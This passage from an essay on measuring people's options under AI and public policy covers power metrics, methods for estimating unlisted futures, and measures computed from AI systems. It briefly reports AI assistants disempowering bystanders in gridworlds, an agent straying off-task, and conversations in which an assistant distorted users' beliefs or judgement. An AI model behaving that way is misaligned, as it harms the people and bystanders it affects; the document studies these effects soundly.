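The choice of reference also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there. This counts as disempowerment because the reference is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. If the reference were having no assistant, leaving the box in place would count as no change.

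Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

A gridworld can show that an assistant may harm bystanders without malice and that a different objective can prevent much of the harm, but not how often this happens in a society. The figures of 27 and 96 per cent are shares of program-generated layouts, and they might change with more boxes or a larger grid. The bystander also never adapts, complains or gets an assistant of its own. In a city, complaints might reduce the harm. But if every resident had an assistant that reserved scarce appointments just in case,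 there might be fewer available to everyone.

### People who do not exist yet

Using P for long-term decisions also requires deciding whom to count. Each person counted adds something to the sum, so adding a person always lowers P, however many options that person has. If ξ is 1, doubling the population while everyone's power stays the same lowers P by exactly one bit. Leaving people out raises P. The pair with 3 and 0 bits scores −0.17, but the first person alone scores 3.

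If people leave the list when they die, the death of a powerless person therefore looks like a great improvement. The list could instead include the dead, and everyone who might yet be born, at zero bits. A death would then usually lower P and a birth would usually raise it, but nobody knows how many people might be born. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed set of humans in their model, and they expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when anyone applies the measure on a very large scale.

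Whether a larger population has more options depends on how we combine individuals' options. A million people with two goals each have more goals in total than 100,000 people with eight each (2 million against 800,000), and more bits (1 million against 300,000). The smaller population has more goals and bits per person, and with ξ at 1 it also has a higher P (−13.6 against −18.9). Dividing the sum in P by the number of people would remove the penalty for size, but the score would still rise if someone with very little power disappeared.

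If the number of future people is fixed, one advantage of the formula is that P depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are. This matters because policies can affect who meets whom and therefore which children are born.

Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P at different times with a similar formula, which gives later times less weight. One of their axioms is that having power sooner is better. In a simple example, each generation is one person and one step of thirty years, and the settings for inequality between people and between times are both 1. One policy gives the present generation 3 bits and the next generation none, while another gives each generation 1 bit. Without discounting, the equal policy wins, as before. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, the next generation has a weight of 0.74. The sums are then 0.865 for the unequal policy and 0.870 for the equal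 one, and since a lower sum is better, the unequal policy narrowly wins. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's and MacAskill's reasons for keeping options open.

The formula also penalises a longer future, for the same reason that it penalises a larger population. A world with a P of 0 that ends after one year scores 0. If it instead lasts a second year at the same level, with a discount of 1 per cent, it scores −0.99. Representing extinction as the end of the sequence therefore makes extinction look attractive. To avoid this, the model would have to keep counting the years after extinction, with everyone at zero power.

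Keeping options open for later generations can take options away from people alive now. If major laws lapse automatically, later voters get to choose again, but present voters cannot commit to protecting a forest permanently. Postponing claims to resources in space restricts anyone who could make such a claim today. If a government postpones an option for twenty years, later generations still get it, but someone with ten years to live loses it entirely.

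The city faces a small version of this conflict. Plan Two keeps three suppliers available for the people living there in fifteen years, many of whom have not yet moved in or been born. If three suppliers cost more than one, today's residents pay more so that future residents have a choice. The city could report the two groups' options separately, so that readers can use the figures without accepting a particular discount rate.

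## Estimating the size of a space that cannot be listed

Suppose the city has decided what counts as one option, how much each is worth, and how to add up different people's options. It still has to work out the separate figures it will report for present and future residents. It can easily list the service plans in two contracts, but nobody can list everything that might happen to the city's residents over twenty years, so the city has to calculate or estimate the number of possibilities.

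### Counting by computer

The number of paths into the future grows with the number of steps and the number of actors making choices. If each of m actors picks one of k actions at each of n steps, there are k^(mn) paths. One resident making Plan Two's four choices, with three options each, has 3⁴, or 81 paths. Four actors (a resident, a supplier, the city and a regulator) with three actions each over the same four steps have 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. Over twenty yearly steps, they have about 10³⁸.

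Totals like these are not always hard to compute. If what can happen next depends only on the present state, a computer can go through the model one step at a time and record how many paths lead to each state, without listing the paths. The work then depends on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of questions. A laptop can handle the twenty-question model, which has about a million states, but a hundred questions define about 10³⁰.

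For larger models, an analyst can write the rules that separate possible futures from impossible ones as a logical formula, and a program can count the combinations of answers that satisfy it. Leslie Valiant proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, as *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) notes. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions when each solution is easy to check. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in the class, and nobody knows one. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) reports that counting the plans that reach a goal within a limited number of steps is equally hard.

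Approximate counting is much easier in practice. ApproxMC, which *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) describes as the state of the art, uses random conditions to divide the solutions into cells of roughly equal size. It lists the solutions in one cell and multiplies that count by the number of cells. If 20 conditions each halve the set and 37 solutions remain, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 39 million. The user chooses the accuracy, for example a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.1 of the true count. The program routinely handles problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, according to *Approximate Model Counting* (2023).

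Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. The guarantee applies only to the formula, not to how well the formula describes the world. If the analyst left out an important rule, the program's count will be within 10 per cent of the formula's true total, but the formula will describe the wrong set of futures.

If nobody can write such a formula but a simulator can generate futures one step at a time, the number of futures can be estimated from random walks. In 1976 the computer scientist Donald Knuth used this method to estimate how many routes cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner without visiting any point twice. He built routes at random, avoiding dead ends, and for each route multiplied the numbers of choices available at every step. The average of these products estimates the total. For example, suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one ending and the right branch to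 three. Half the walks then give 2 × 1 = 2 and half give 2 × 3 = 6, so the average is 4, the correct total. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) recounts that Knuth estimated (1.6 ± 0.3) × 10²⁴ routes from a few thousand walks. Computers have since found the exact number, which is about 1.57 × 10²⁴.

The method can also fail badly without warning. Bousquet-Mélou (2011), in *On the importance sampling of self-avoiding walks*, studied routes that may go north, south or east on a grid of side k. The variance of the products, divided by the square of their average, is 2^(k(k+1))/(k+1)^(2k). When k is 10, this ratio is about 2 trillion, so an estimate with a standard error of 10 per cent would take about 200 trillion walks. If routes may only go north or east, the same ratio grows no faster than the square root of k. The variance comes from rare routes with enormous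 products. A few thousand walks will probably miss them, and the margin of error calculated from those walks will then be far too small. A policy simulator would have the same weakness if a few unlikely events opened up most of the possible futures.

### Estimating from a sample of scenarios

If the city has neither a formula nor a simulator, it could ask people to write scenarios and count how often the scenarios repeat. The statistics for this come from ecology. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) distinguishes predicting how much we will discover from estimating how much there is to discover.

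Suppose the city collects 100 scenarios for its benefits service in 2046. After merging those that describe the same future at the agreed grain, it has 40 distinct scenarios, of which 20 appeared once, 5 appeared twice and 15 appeared more often. Write f₁ for the number that appeared once and f₂ for the number that appeared twice. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total as

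distinct scenarios seen + f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 80.

So at least as many scenarios are missing as the city has seen.

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every scenario turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, the number of scenarios that appear once is λ times the number that never appear, and the number that appear twice is λ/2 times the number that appear once. Here 20 scenarios appear once and 5 appear twice, so λ/2 is 5/20 and λ is 0.5. The number of unseen scenarios is therefore 20/0.5 = 40.

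The scenarios can't all be equally common. If 80 scenarios each appeared 0.5 times on average, only about one would appear three or more times, but 15 did in this sample. Differences in how common the scenarios are can only raise the expected number of unseen ones above what the formula suggests, so Chao1 gives a lower bound. Suppose there are another 1,000 possible scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the next one somebody writes. A sample of 100 would include about one of them, appearing once. Adding these scenarios would therefore raise the true number by 1,000 but the estimate only from 80 to about 85.

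The lower bound holds only on average and for large samples, so a single sample can still give too high an estimate. The estimate is also sensitive to f₂, the number of scenarios that appear twice. Raising f₂ from 5 to 8 gives an estimate of 65, and lowering it to 3 gives 107. Schmitz and Rahmann tested estimators on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals in 10,000 species. Chao1's estimates were far too low when the sample contained only 1 to 5 per cent of the population, and too high for one mix of species when the sample exceeded 40 per cent.

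Even so, *Saved in translation?*, a study of medieval French and Dutch literature, uses Chao1 on the grounds that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate best guess. That is reasonable for policy too, as long as officials remember that when the estimate is "at least 80", the true number could still be a million.

Merging the scenarios correctly also matters, because the estimate depends heavily on those that appear once. If 5 of those 20 are only rewordings of common scenarios, there are really 35 distinct scenarios and f₁ is 15, so the estimate drops from 80 to 57.5. Biologists have the same problem when errors in reading DNA add nonexistent species to their counts. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* deals with it by estimating the true number of species that appear once instead of using the observed number. The city could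 use a simpler method and have two people merge the scenarios separately, then compare their results.

### Writers who read each other

Chao1 also assumes independent sampling, which means that a scenario's chance of turning up next doesn't depend on which scenarios have turned up before. Workshop participants break this assumption when they read each other's work.

Suppose the writers share a document, and someone copies each of ten scenarios that had appeared only once. The city still has 40 distinct scenarios, but 10 now appear once and 15 appear twice, so the estimate falls to 40 + 10²/30, or about 43. Now suppose the writers try to be original instead. For four of the five scenarios that had originally appeared twice, the second writer sees that the scenario is already there and invents a new one. The city then has 44 distinct scenarios, with 28 appearing once and one appearing twice,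 and the estimate rises to 44 + 28²/2 = 436. The estimate changes because the writers respond to each other's work, even though the range of possible futures is the same in all three cases.

Language models that read each other's scenarios would cause the same distortions. Separate sessions with a single model avoid them, because no session includes another's output, and 10,000 sessions cost little. But the estimate then covers only the scenarios this model tends to write. Running more sessions will not reveal futures the model never writes about, and models trained on much the same text will probably omit many of the same futures.

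A partial solution is to treat each workshop, not each scenario, as one draw. Eriksson proves that several estimators still work when finds come in groups, provided the groups are independent and limited in size. The size limit is necessary because if all the animals on an island live in one cave, an expedition finds either every species or none, and a failed expedition learns nothing about how many there are. Scenarios can cluster in the same way when a family of futures depends on one idea that none of the writers has had.

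### How far a sample can reach

Even a small sample can give a good estimate of the chance that the next scenario will be new. That chance is roughly the share of the sample that appeared only once, here 20/100, or 20 per cent. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove a limit on this estimate's error that depends only on the sample size. They also cite a sharper limit, under which the typical error for a sample of 100 is at most about 10 percentage points, however many unseen scenarios there are. This too requires independent draws.

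Estimating the total is much harder. If all futures are equally likely to be drawn, the first repeat takes roughly as many draws as the square root of the total. That is about a thousand draws for a model with twenty yes-or-no questions, but about 10¹⁵ for one with a hundred. Until a future repeats, we can infer little from the sample except that the space is large.

If some types of future can be arbitrarily rare, no method can estimate how many types there are, because any number of them could be missing from the sample. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, therefore assume that every type has a probability of at least 1/k. Seeing every type then takes a sample on the order of k log k. Gregory and Paul Valiant had already shown that estimating the number of types takes a sample of only about k/log k. Their method finds mixes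 of common and rare types that would produce roughly the pattern of repeats seen in the sample, and chooses the mix with the fewest types. Wu and Yang found how the required sample size grows with the desired accuracy, and confirmed that no method is reliable with samples much smaller than k/log k. If k is one million, k/log k is about 72,000 and k log k is about 14 million.

A language model could write 72,000 scenarios. The assumption about k is harder to justify, because nobody can guarantee that every possible future has at least a one in a million chance of being the next one the model writes.

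Predicting how many new scenarios a further sample would contain is also difficult. The classical method, by I. J. Good and George Toulmin, adds the number of scenarios that appeared once, subtracts the number that appeared twice, adds the number that appeared three times, and so on. This works if the new sample is no larger than the old one. If it is twice as large, the weights double at each step, so a scenario that appeared nine times adds 512 to the prediction and one that appeared ten times subtracts 1,024. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reduced these swings and proved that, from an old sample of size n, predictions can reach a new sample up to about log n times as large, but no further. Increasing the old sample from 100 scenarios to 10,000 only doubles log n.

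Going further requires an assumption about the scenarios nobody has seen. Eriksson, following earlier work, assumes that scenario frequencies follow a power law, with a long tail of ever rarer types. The number of distinct scenarios then grows as the sample size raised to the power of f₁ divided by the number of distinct scenarios seen, here 20/40, or a half. A sample a hundred times as large would contain ten times as many distinct scenarios, or 400, and the number would keep growing without limit as the sample grew. The city's sample is consistent with both this prediction and Chao1's "at least 80".

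An upper limit on the number of types would help. *Estimating the Richness of a Population* adjusts Chao1 for an archaeological problem in which there were at most 108 possible classes of artefact. Planners can create a similar limit by deciding in advance which features of the future to consider.

### Multiplying out the factors

Morphological analysis starts with a table of the factors that matter and a few possible values for each. The analyst then forms every combination with one value per factor and removes those whose values contradict each other.

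*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions, such as a fast or moderate takeoff. Six dimensions concern the technology: its capability and generality, how it spreads, how fast it takes off, the technical paradigm, what might accelerate it, and the timeline. Three cover the dynamics of any race to build it, the dominant risk, and the technical risk. Five concern control: technical safety, the actors, the region, international governance, and companies' own governance and safety standards. Multiplying the number of conditions in each dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

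Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions, but their multiplication uses 46. If the missing one belongs to a dimension counted as having three conditions, including it raises the number of possible futures by a third, or about five million, to 20,155,392.

Striking out contradictions has an even larger effect. Nobody can check 15 million combinations by hand, so analysts check pairs of conditions instead. Striking out a contradictory pair removes every combination that contains it. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs from different dimensions, and striking out one pair removes between 0.9 and 1.7 million combinations. Each combination contains 91 pairs and remains only if none of them is struck out. If analysts struck out 5 per cent of pairs at random, about 142,000 combinations would remain on average, and if they struck out 10 per cent, about 1,000 would.

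Real judgements are not random, but they are often matters of degree. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which used the method to imagine distant futures, scored the consistency of each pair from 0 to 3 and kept those that scored 2 or 3. The language model Claude supplied arguments, and people made the decisions. A slightly more lenient panel could have kept many times as many futures. Checking pairs can also miss contradictions among three conditions. For example, a budget that can pay for any two of three programmes passes every check on pairs, but it can't pay for all three.

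These objections do not apply to how Kilian and colleagues used the method. They asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition, and used the table to find combinations that planners might otherwise overlook. But the total mostly reflects the size of the table and the strictness of the panel, rather than how many futures are possible.

### Futures that nobody has thought of

A table can't contain a factor that nobody has thought of. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that this problem has no solution, even in principle. His favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a door open or scrape putty off a window. There is no complete list of its uses and no procedure for generating the next one. Evolution is similar, since an organ with one function may acquire another in new surroundings. Kauffman concludes that we can't assign probabilities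 to such developments. We know every possible result of a thousand coin tosses in advance, but nobody knows all the possible results of evolution or of an economy.

I think Kauffman is right about options as people normally describe them. One reply is that a sufficiently detailed physical description covers everything, and Carter's grid of small cells in space and time does include every movement anyone could make with a screwdriver. But the grid doesn't show which of those movements are new uses, and people who want to keep options open mostly care about uses.

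The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that the usual models of knowledge cannot represent this kind of ignorance. These models start with a list of possible states of the world, and a person knows something if it holds in every state she considers possible. Suppose a planner is unaware of some event, meaning that it has never crossed her mind. It seems natural to require three things of her unawareness: she does not know about the event and does not know that she doesn't know; she is unaware of being unaware of it; and she can never know that she is unaware of this particular event.

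By the third requirement, "the planner does not know that she is unaware of the event" is true in every state. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so the planner knows this statement. But if she is unaware of the event, then by the second requirement she is also unaware of her unawareness, and so by the first she can't know the statement. This contradiction means that a planner in a standard model is never unaware of anything. The model can represent her doubt about which listed future will happen, but not her failure to think of a possible future.

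In 2001 the same economists built on Kreps's work on menus by showing how to use a person's ranking of menus to infer what future tastes she is allowing for, without anyone else listing them. A resident who pays extra for a contract she can leave early is preparing for something, even if she can't say what. Her payment puts a value on flexibility but doesn't measure how many futures there are, and somebody still has to list the options on the menus.

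Recent forecasts about AI show that people can be far off even on questions they have already thought to ask. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

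These forecasters had considered the right events but got the dates and sizes wrong, so their record is only indirect evidence about futures nobody has conceived. It bears more directly on whether to leave out unlikely futures before counting. Todd put the chance of such a mathematical result by December 2027 at 7 per cent. A team that relied on this estimate and dropped every development with a chance below 10 per cent would have left out a result that then occurred. Asking more experts would not have helped much, because most of them erred in the same direction.

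Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and by Todd's account events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The outcome fell within the stated range for three of Todd's own five formal forecasts. A panel that deliberately includes people with extreme views will probably miss less of what happens than one that seeks consensus.

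### Comparing two policies without knowing the totals

A government choosing between two policies may only need to know which one leaves more futures open, and roughly by how much, rather than how many each leaves open. Whether this comparison is easier to make than a full count depends on how much the two policies have in common.

Deciding which of two spaces is larger can be as hard for a computer as counting them. Complexity theorists put such comparisons in a separate class, PP, which *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) defines. But a fast way to compare any two spaces could also be used to find the size of one, by comparing it with spaces of known size and halving the range each time. For a space defined by twenty yes-or-no questions, this would take about twenty comparisons.

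Approximate counting can compare two policies much more precisely if it counts only the futures they don't share. Suppose each policy leaves about a million futures open. If a program estimates each total to within a factor of 1.1, the errors can hide a difference of 50,000. Now suppose the program counts only the futures that one policy leaves open and the other doesn't. If there are 60,000 for the first policy and 10,000 for the second, estimates with the same accuracy put the first policy's lead between about 44,000 and 57,000. This works best when the policies share most of their futures, because errors in counting the shared futures no longer affect the comparison.

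Using the same sample of scenarios for both policies similarly makes the comparison more precise. Suppose experts judge 200 scenarios and find that 90 are possible under both policies, 15 only under the first, 5 only under the second and 90 under neither. The share of scenarios judged possible is 5 percentage points higher under the first policy, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. With a separate sample of 200 for each policy, the standard error would be about 5 points, and each sample would have to be about five times as large to match the accuracy of the shared one. Even with a shared sample, the result describes only the kinds of scenarios people happen to write, which may not represent all possible futures.

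Subtracting one Chao1 estimate from another is a mistake because each is a lower bound. If one policy leaves at least 80 futures open and the other at least 60, the second may still leave more. *Saved in translation?* extends Chao1 to the number of types two collections share. This could help the city judge how much two policies overlap, but it would not show which leaves more futures open.

Ratios are often easier to estimate than differences. Like the extra questions on the longer list, anything unknown that neither policy affects multiplies both totals equally, so their ratio stays the same, but the difference between them remains as uncertain as the totals themselves. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) reports that Knuth also used his random walks to estimate the share of routes that pass through the centre of the grid, which came to 81 ± 10 per cent. Closing the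 centre would therefore remove about four-fifths of the routes. That share is more useful to a planner than a total of 10²⁴, although the estimate could be badly wrong if the walks missed rare routes with enormous products.

The city could also check which choices remain open, rather than count possible futures. Speck and colleagues call a step a "facet" if some successful plans include it and others leave it out. In their example, a researcher has to wake up, travel to a conference and give a talk, but getting ready first is optional, so it is a facet. Finding out whether a step is a facet is still hard in the worst case, but probably much easier than counting plans. The city could use this test to check whether residents can get a decision reviewed both with and without the supplier's assistant. If a policy makes the assistant compulsory, the city can tell that residents have lost a choice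 without counting plans.

All these shortcuts rely on the unlisted futures being similar under both policies. That is hard to believe when the policies differ mainly in how open they are to new ideas. If Plan Two lets new suppliers bid every five years, one of them may offer a service that nobody has thought of yet. Under Plan One, that supplier would have to wait twenty years. A comparison based on today's scenarios would miss this advantage, which could easily be the largest difference between the plans.

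## Measures that can be computed from AI systems today

Researchers have used the records that AI systems already leave to estimate how much an AI agent influences its surroundings, how varied AI output is, and how often people hand over their judgement to an AI system. Each estimate is a proxy for the number of options, which nobody can count because some options are services that no supplier has invented yet.

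### How much an AI agent influences what happens

A language agent is a language model that acts by itself, for example by browsing websites or filling in forms. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes EELMA, a program that estimates such an agent's empowerment, the information measure of how much its actions affect what comes next. The program needs only a log of what the agent read, what it did, and what it read some steps later, without a list of goals or a record of whether the agent succeeded.

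If the agent takes action a in state s, the influence of that action on a later state s* is

log₂ [P(s*|s,a) / P(s*|s)].

EELMA compares how likely a later state is once we know the agent's action with how likely it was before we knew the action. It estimates the average of this comparison over everything the agent did, in bits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Because the average uses the actions the agent took, an action it never takes adds nothing, as in Rommeswinkel's measure for people.

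The obvious way to estimate these probabilities is to count how often each text follows each action. This works only if the log always describes the same state in the same words. One line might put the agent "at (1,2)" and another "at x=1, y=2", and a simple count treats these as different states. This can make an action's estimated influence too low or too high. If every description of the starting point is unique, the log contains only one action from each, so there is nothing to compare it with and the estimate is zero. If the starting point is always described the same way but every later text is unique, each later text has followed exactly one action, so the action looks decisive even if it did nothing.

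EELMA avoids this by first turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The two descriptions of the square end up in nearly the same place. Given the agent's current text, the program then learns to pick out the text that came later in the same run from a batch that also contains texts from other runs. With enough training, the score it gives the right text approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely that text is in this situation than in general. The program also learns a second score that takes the agent's action into account. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the action's own contribution.

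Suppose a website has eight pages that appear equally often in the log. From the current page, the agent clicks one of two links equally often, and each leads to a different page. Knowing the current page raises the chance of predicting the later page correctly from 1/8 to 1/2, a gain of 2 bits. Also knowing the click raises it to 1, for a total gain of 3 bits, so the click contributes 1 bit. The later page's overall frequency cancels out in the subtraction, so EELMA never has to estimate it.

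Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two small games where they could calculate the true values directly. One was a 5 × 5 grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with 81 possible positions. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. When a language model reworded the descriptions, EELMA's typical error in the Tower of Hanoi was 0.13 bits, compared with 0.44 bits for counting. But an agent's influence in that game averaged only about 0.3 bits, so EELMA is better at ranking situations by an agent's influence than at measuring that influence.

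The results in more realistic settings are mixed. Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a test that uses working copies of websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment did better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of variety in an agent's behaviour did worse, at 0.16 or below.

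Activity unrelated to the task can also raise the score. One model left the copy of Reddit for outside websites in 40 per cent of its runs, and the unrelated pages it visited counted as influence. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, empowerment rose with model size for airline tasks but fell with size for retail tasks, although all three models failed at least 93 per cent of the retail tasks. The smaller models made up invalid commands and got a different error message each time, which EELMA also counted as influence.

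EELMA may be most useful for detecting when an agent gains access to something. In one test, an agent had to find a password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. EELMA had not been set up to treat logging in as important, but it gave typing valid login details an average score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the two scores contain errors that don't fully cancel.)

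All these figures measure the agent's influence, not the options of the people around it. An agent can gain influence at those people's expense, as happened to some bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grids. A benefits assistant that could reject claims on its own would probably score higher than one that could only draft recommendations, even though residents might well be worse off. To measure residents' options, the city would have to log what residents do and what happens to them afterwards.

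### How alike AI answers are

People who ask an AI system for ideas choose among its suggestions and their own. If every system suggests the same few ideas, many other options will remain available without anyone hearing of them.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. They put 100 of these to 25 language models, repeating each request 50 times per model, and compared the embeddings of the answers. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

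Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they share no topic, and Jiang and colleagues call this figure just a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

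Nobody knows whether people would do better than the models. Time as a river is among the oldest human metaphors, so models that keep using it may be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with online workers but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected most of the answers came from language models.

They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label the ideas in them. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The effective number of metaphors (with α at 1) was 6.2, but much of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. A resident who asks an assistant for a single suggestion may therefore see far less variety than one who asks for a list.

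Embedding measures and counts of ideas can also respond differently to the same instruction. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one embedding measure of variety more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. An official who looked only at embeddings might conclude that the instruction had produced many more ideas, when most of the change was in the wording.

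### Whether AI narrows research

Published papers can be used to study what people do with AI, as well as what the models write. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Hao and colleagues then placed the papers in an embedding space designed for science and measured the diameter of the region covered by a sample of them.

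Samples of AI papers covered a region 4.63 per cent smaller than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same problems without building on one another's results. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards topics with plenty of data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, so individual scientists have a strong incentive to use AI, whatever the cause of the difference.

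But the 4.63 per cent is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a decline over time. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, and adding a tight cluster of papers to a field does not shrink the rest of it. Science as a whole narrows only if researchers abandon other topics to join the cluster, and this comparison does not measure whether they do. One result even suggests the opposite, since the papers that build on a given AI paper cover a region 3.46 per cent wider than those that build on a given non-AI paper.

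Papers that share any one method might also cluster on a few topics. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly addresses this. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics is 20 percentage points higher among those that use AI than among the rest, while works with non-AI methods are about as varied as works that report no method. However, the non-AI group combines many techniques, and papers that use any one of them might cover as narrow a range of topics as papers that use AI.

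Studies of the years since chatbots became common disagree. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much the vocabulary of two random papers overlaps, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling steadily since long before 2022. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of the decline came from standard passages about licences, data sharing and authors' roles. Removing 105 stock phrases, which reflected changes in journals' templates rather than a loss of ideas, brought the trend much closer to flat.

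Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields each published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16 per cent more than the earlier trend predicted. Authors whose papers showed more signs of AI writing explored more widely, but they had already done so before 2022, so the study does not show that AI caused the change.

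Individual scientists can broaden their work while research as a whole narrows. Suppose ten scientists each work in a different field, and then each starts writing half their papers on machine learning. Each now covers two fields, but the effective number of fields (with α at 2) falls from 10 to 3.6. This effect cannot fully explain why the studies disagree, because Zheng and colleagues also found that papers in major fields became less concentrated on a few topics. The choice of period may also matter. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), language models at first widened the region that medical papers covered but eventually shrank it.

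### Judgement handed over in conversation

AI can also change how a person chooses among their options without removing any of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

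Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for such harm. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for distortion of beliefs, of value judgements and of actions. Confirming a user's delusions counts as severe, and so does taking over many decisions in different parts of their life.

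Anthropic reports that the most common severe risk was distortion of beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Signs that harm had happened were rarer. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. These last two figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a conversation to report that the advice was bad.

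Customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these ratings. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who was giving feedback.

The published margins of error reflect the number of conversations, not mistakes in rating them. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The problem is so rare that wrongly rating 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe would alone produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the figure for beliefs. The screening step also misses about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the measured rate.

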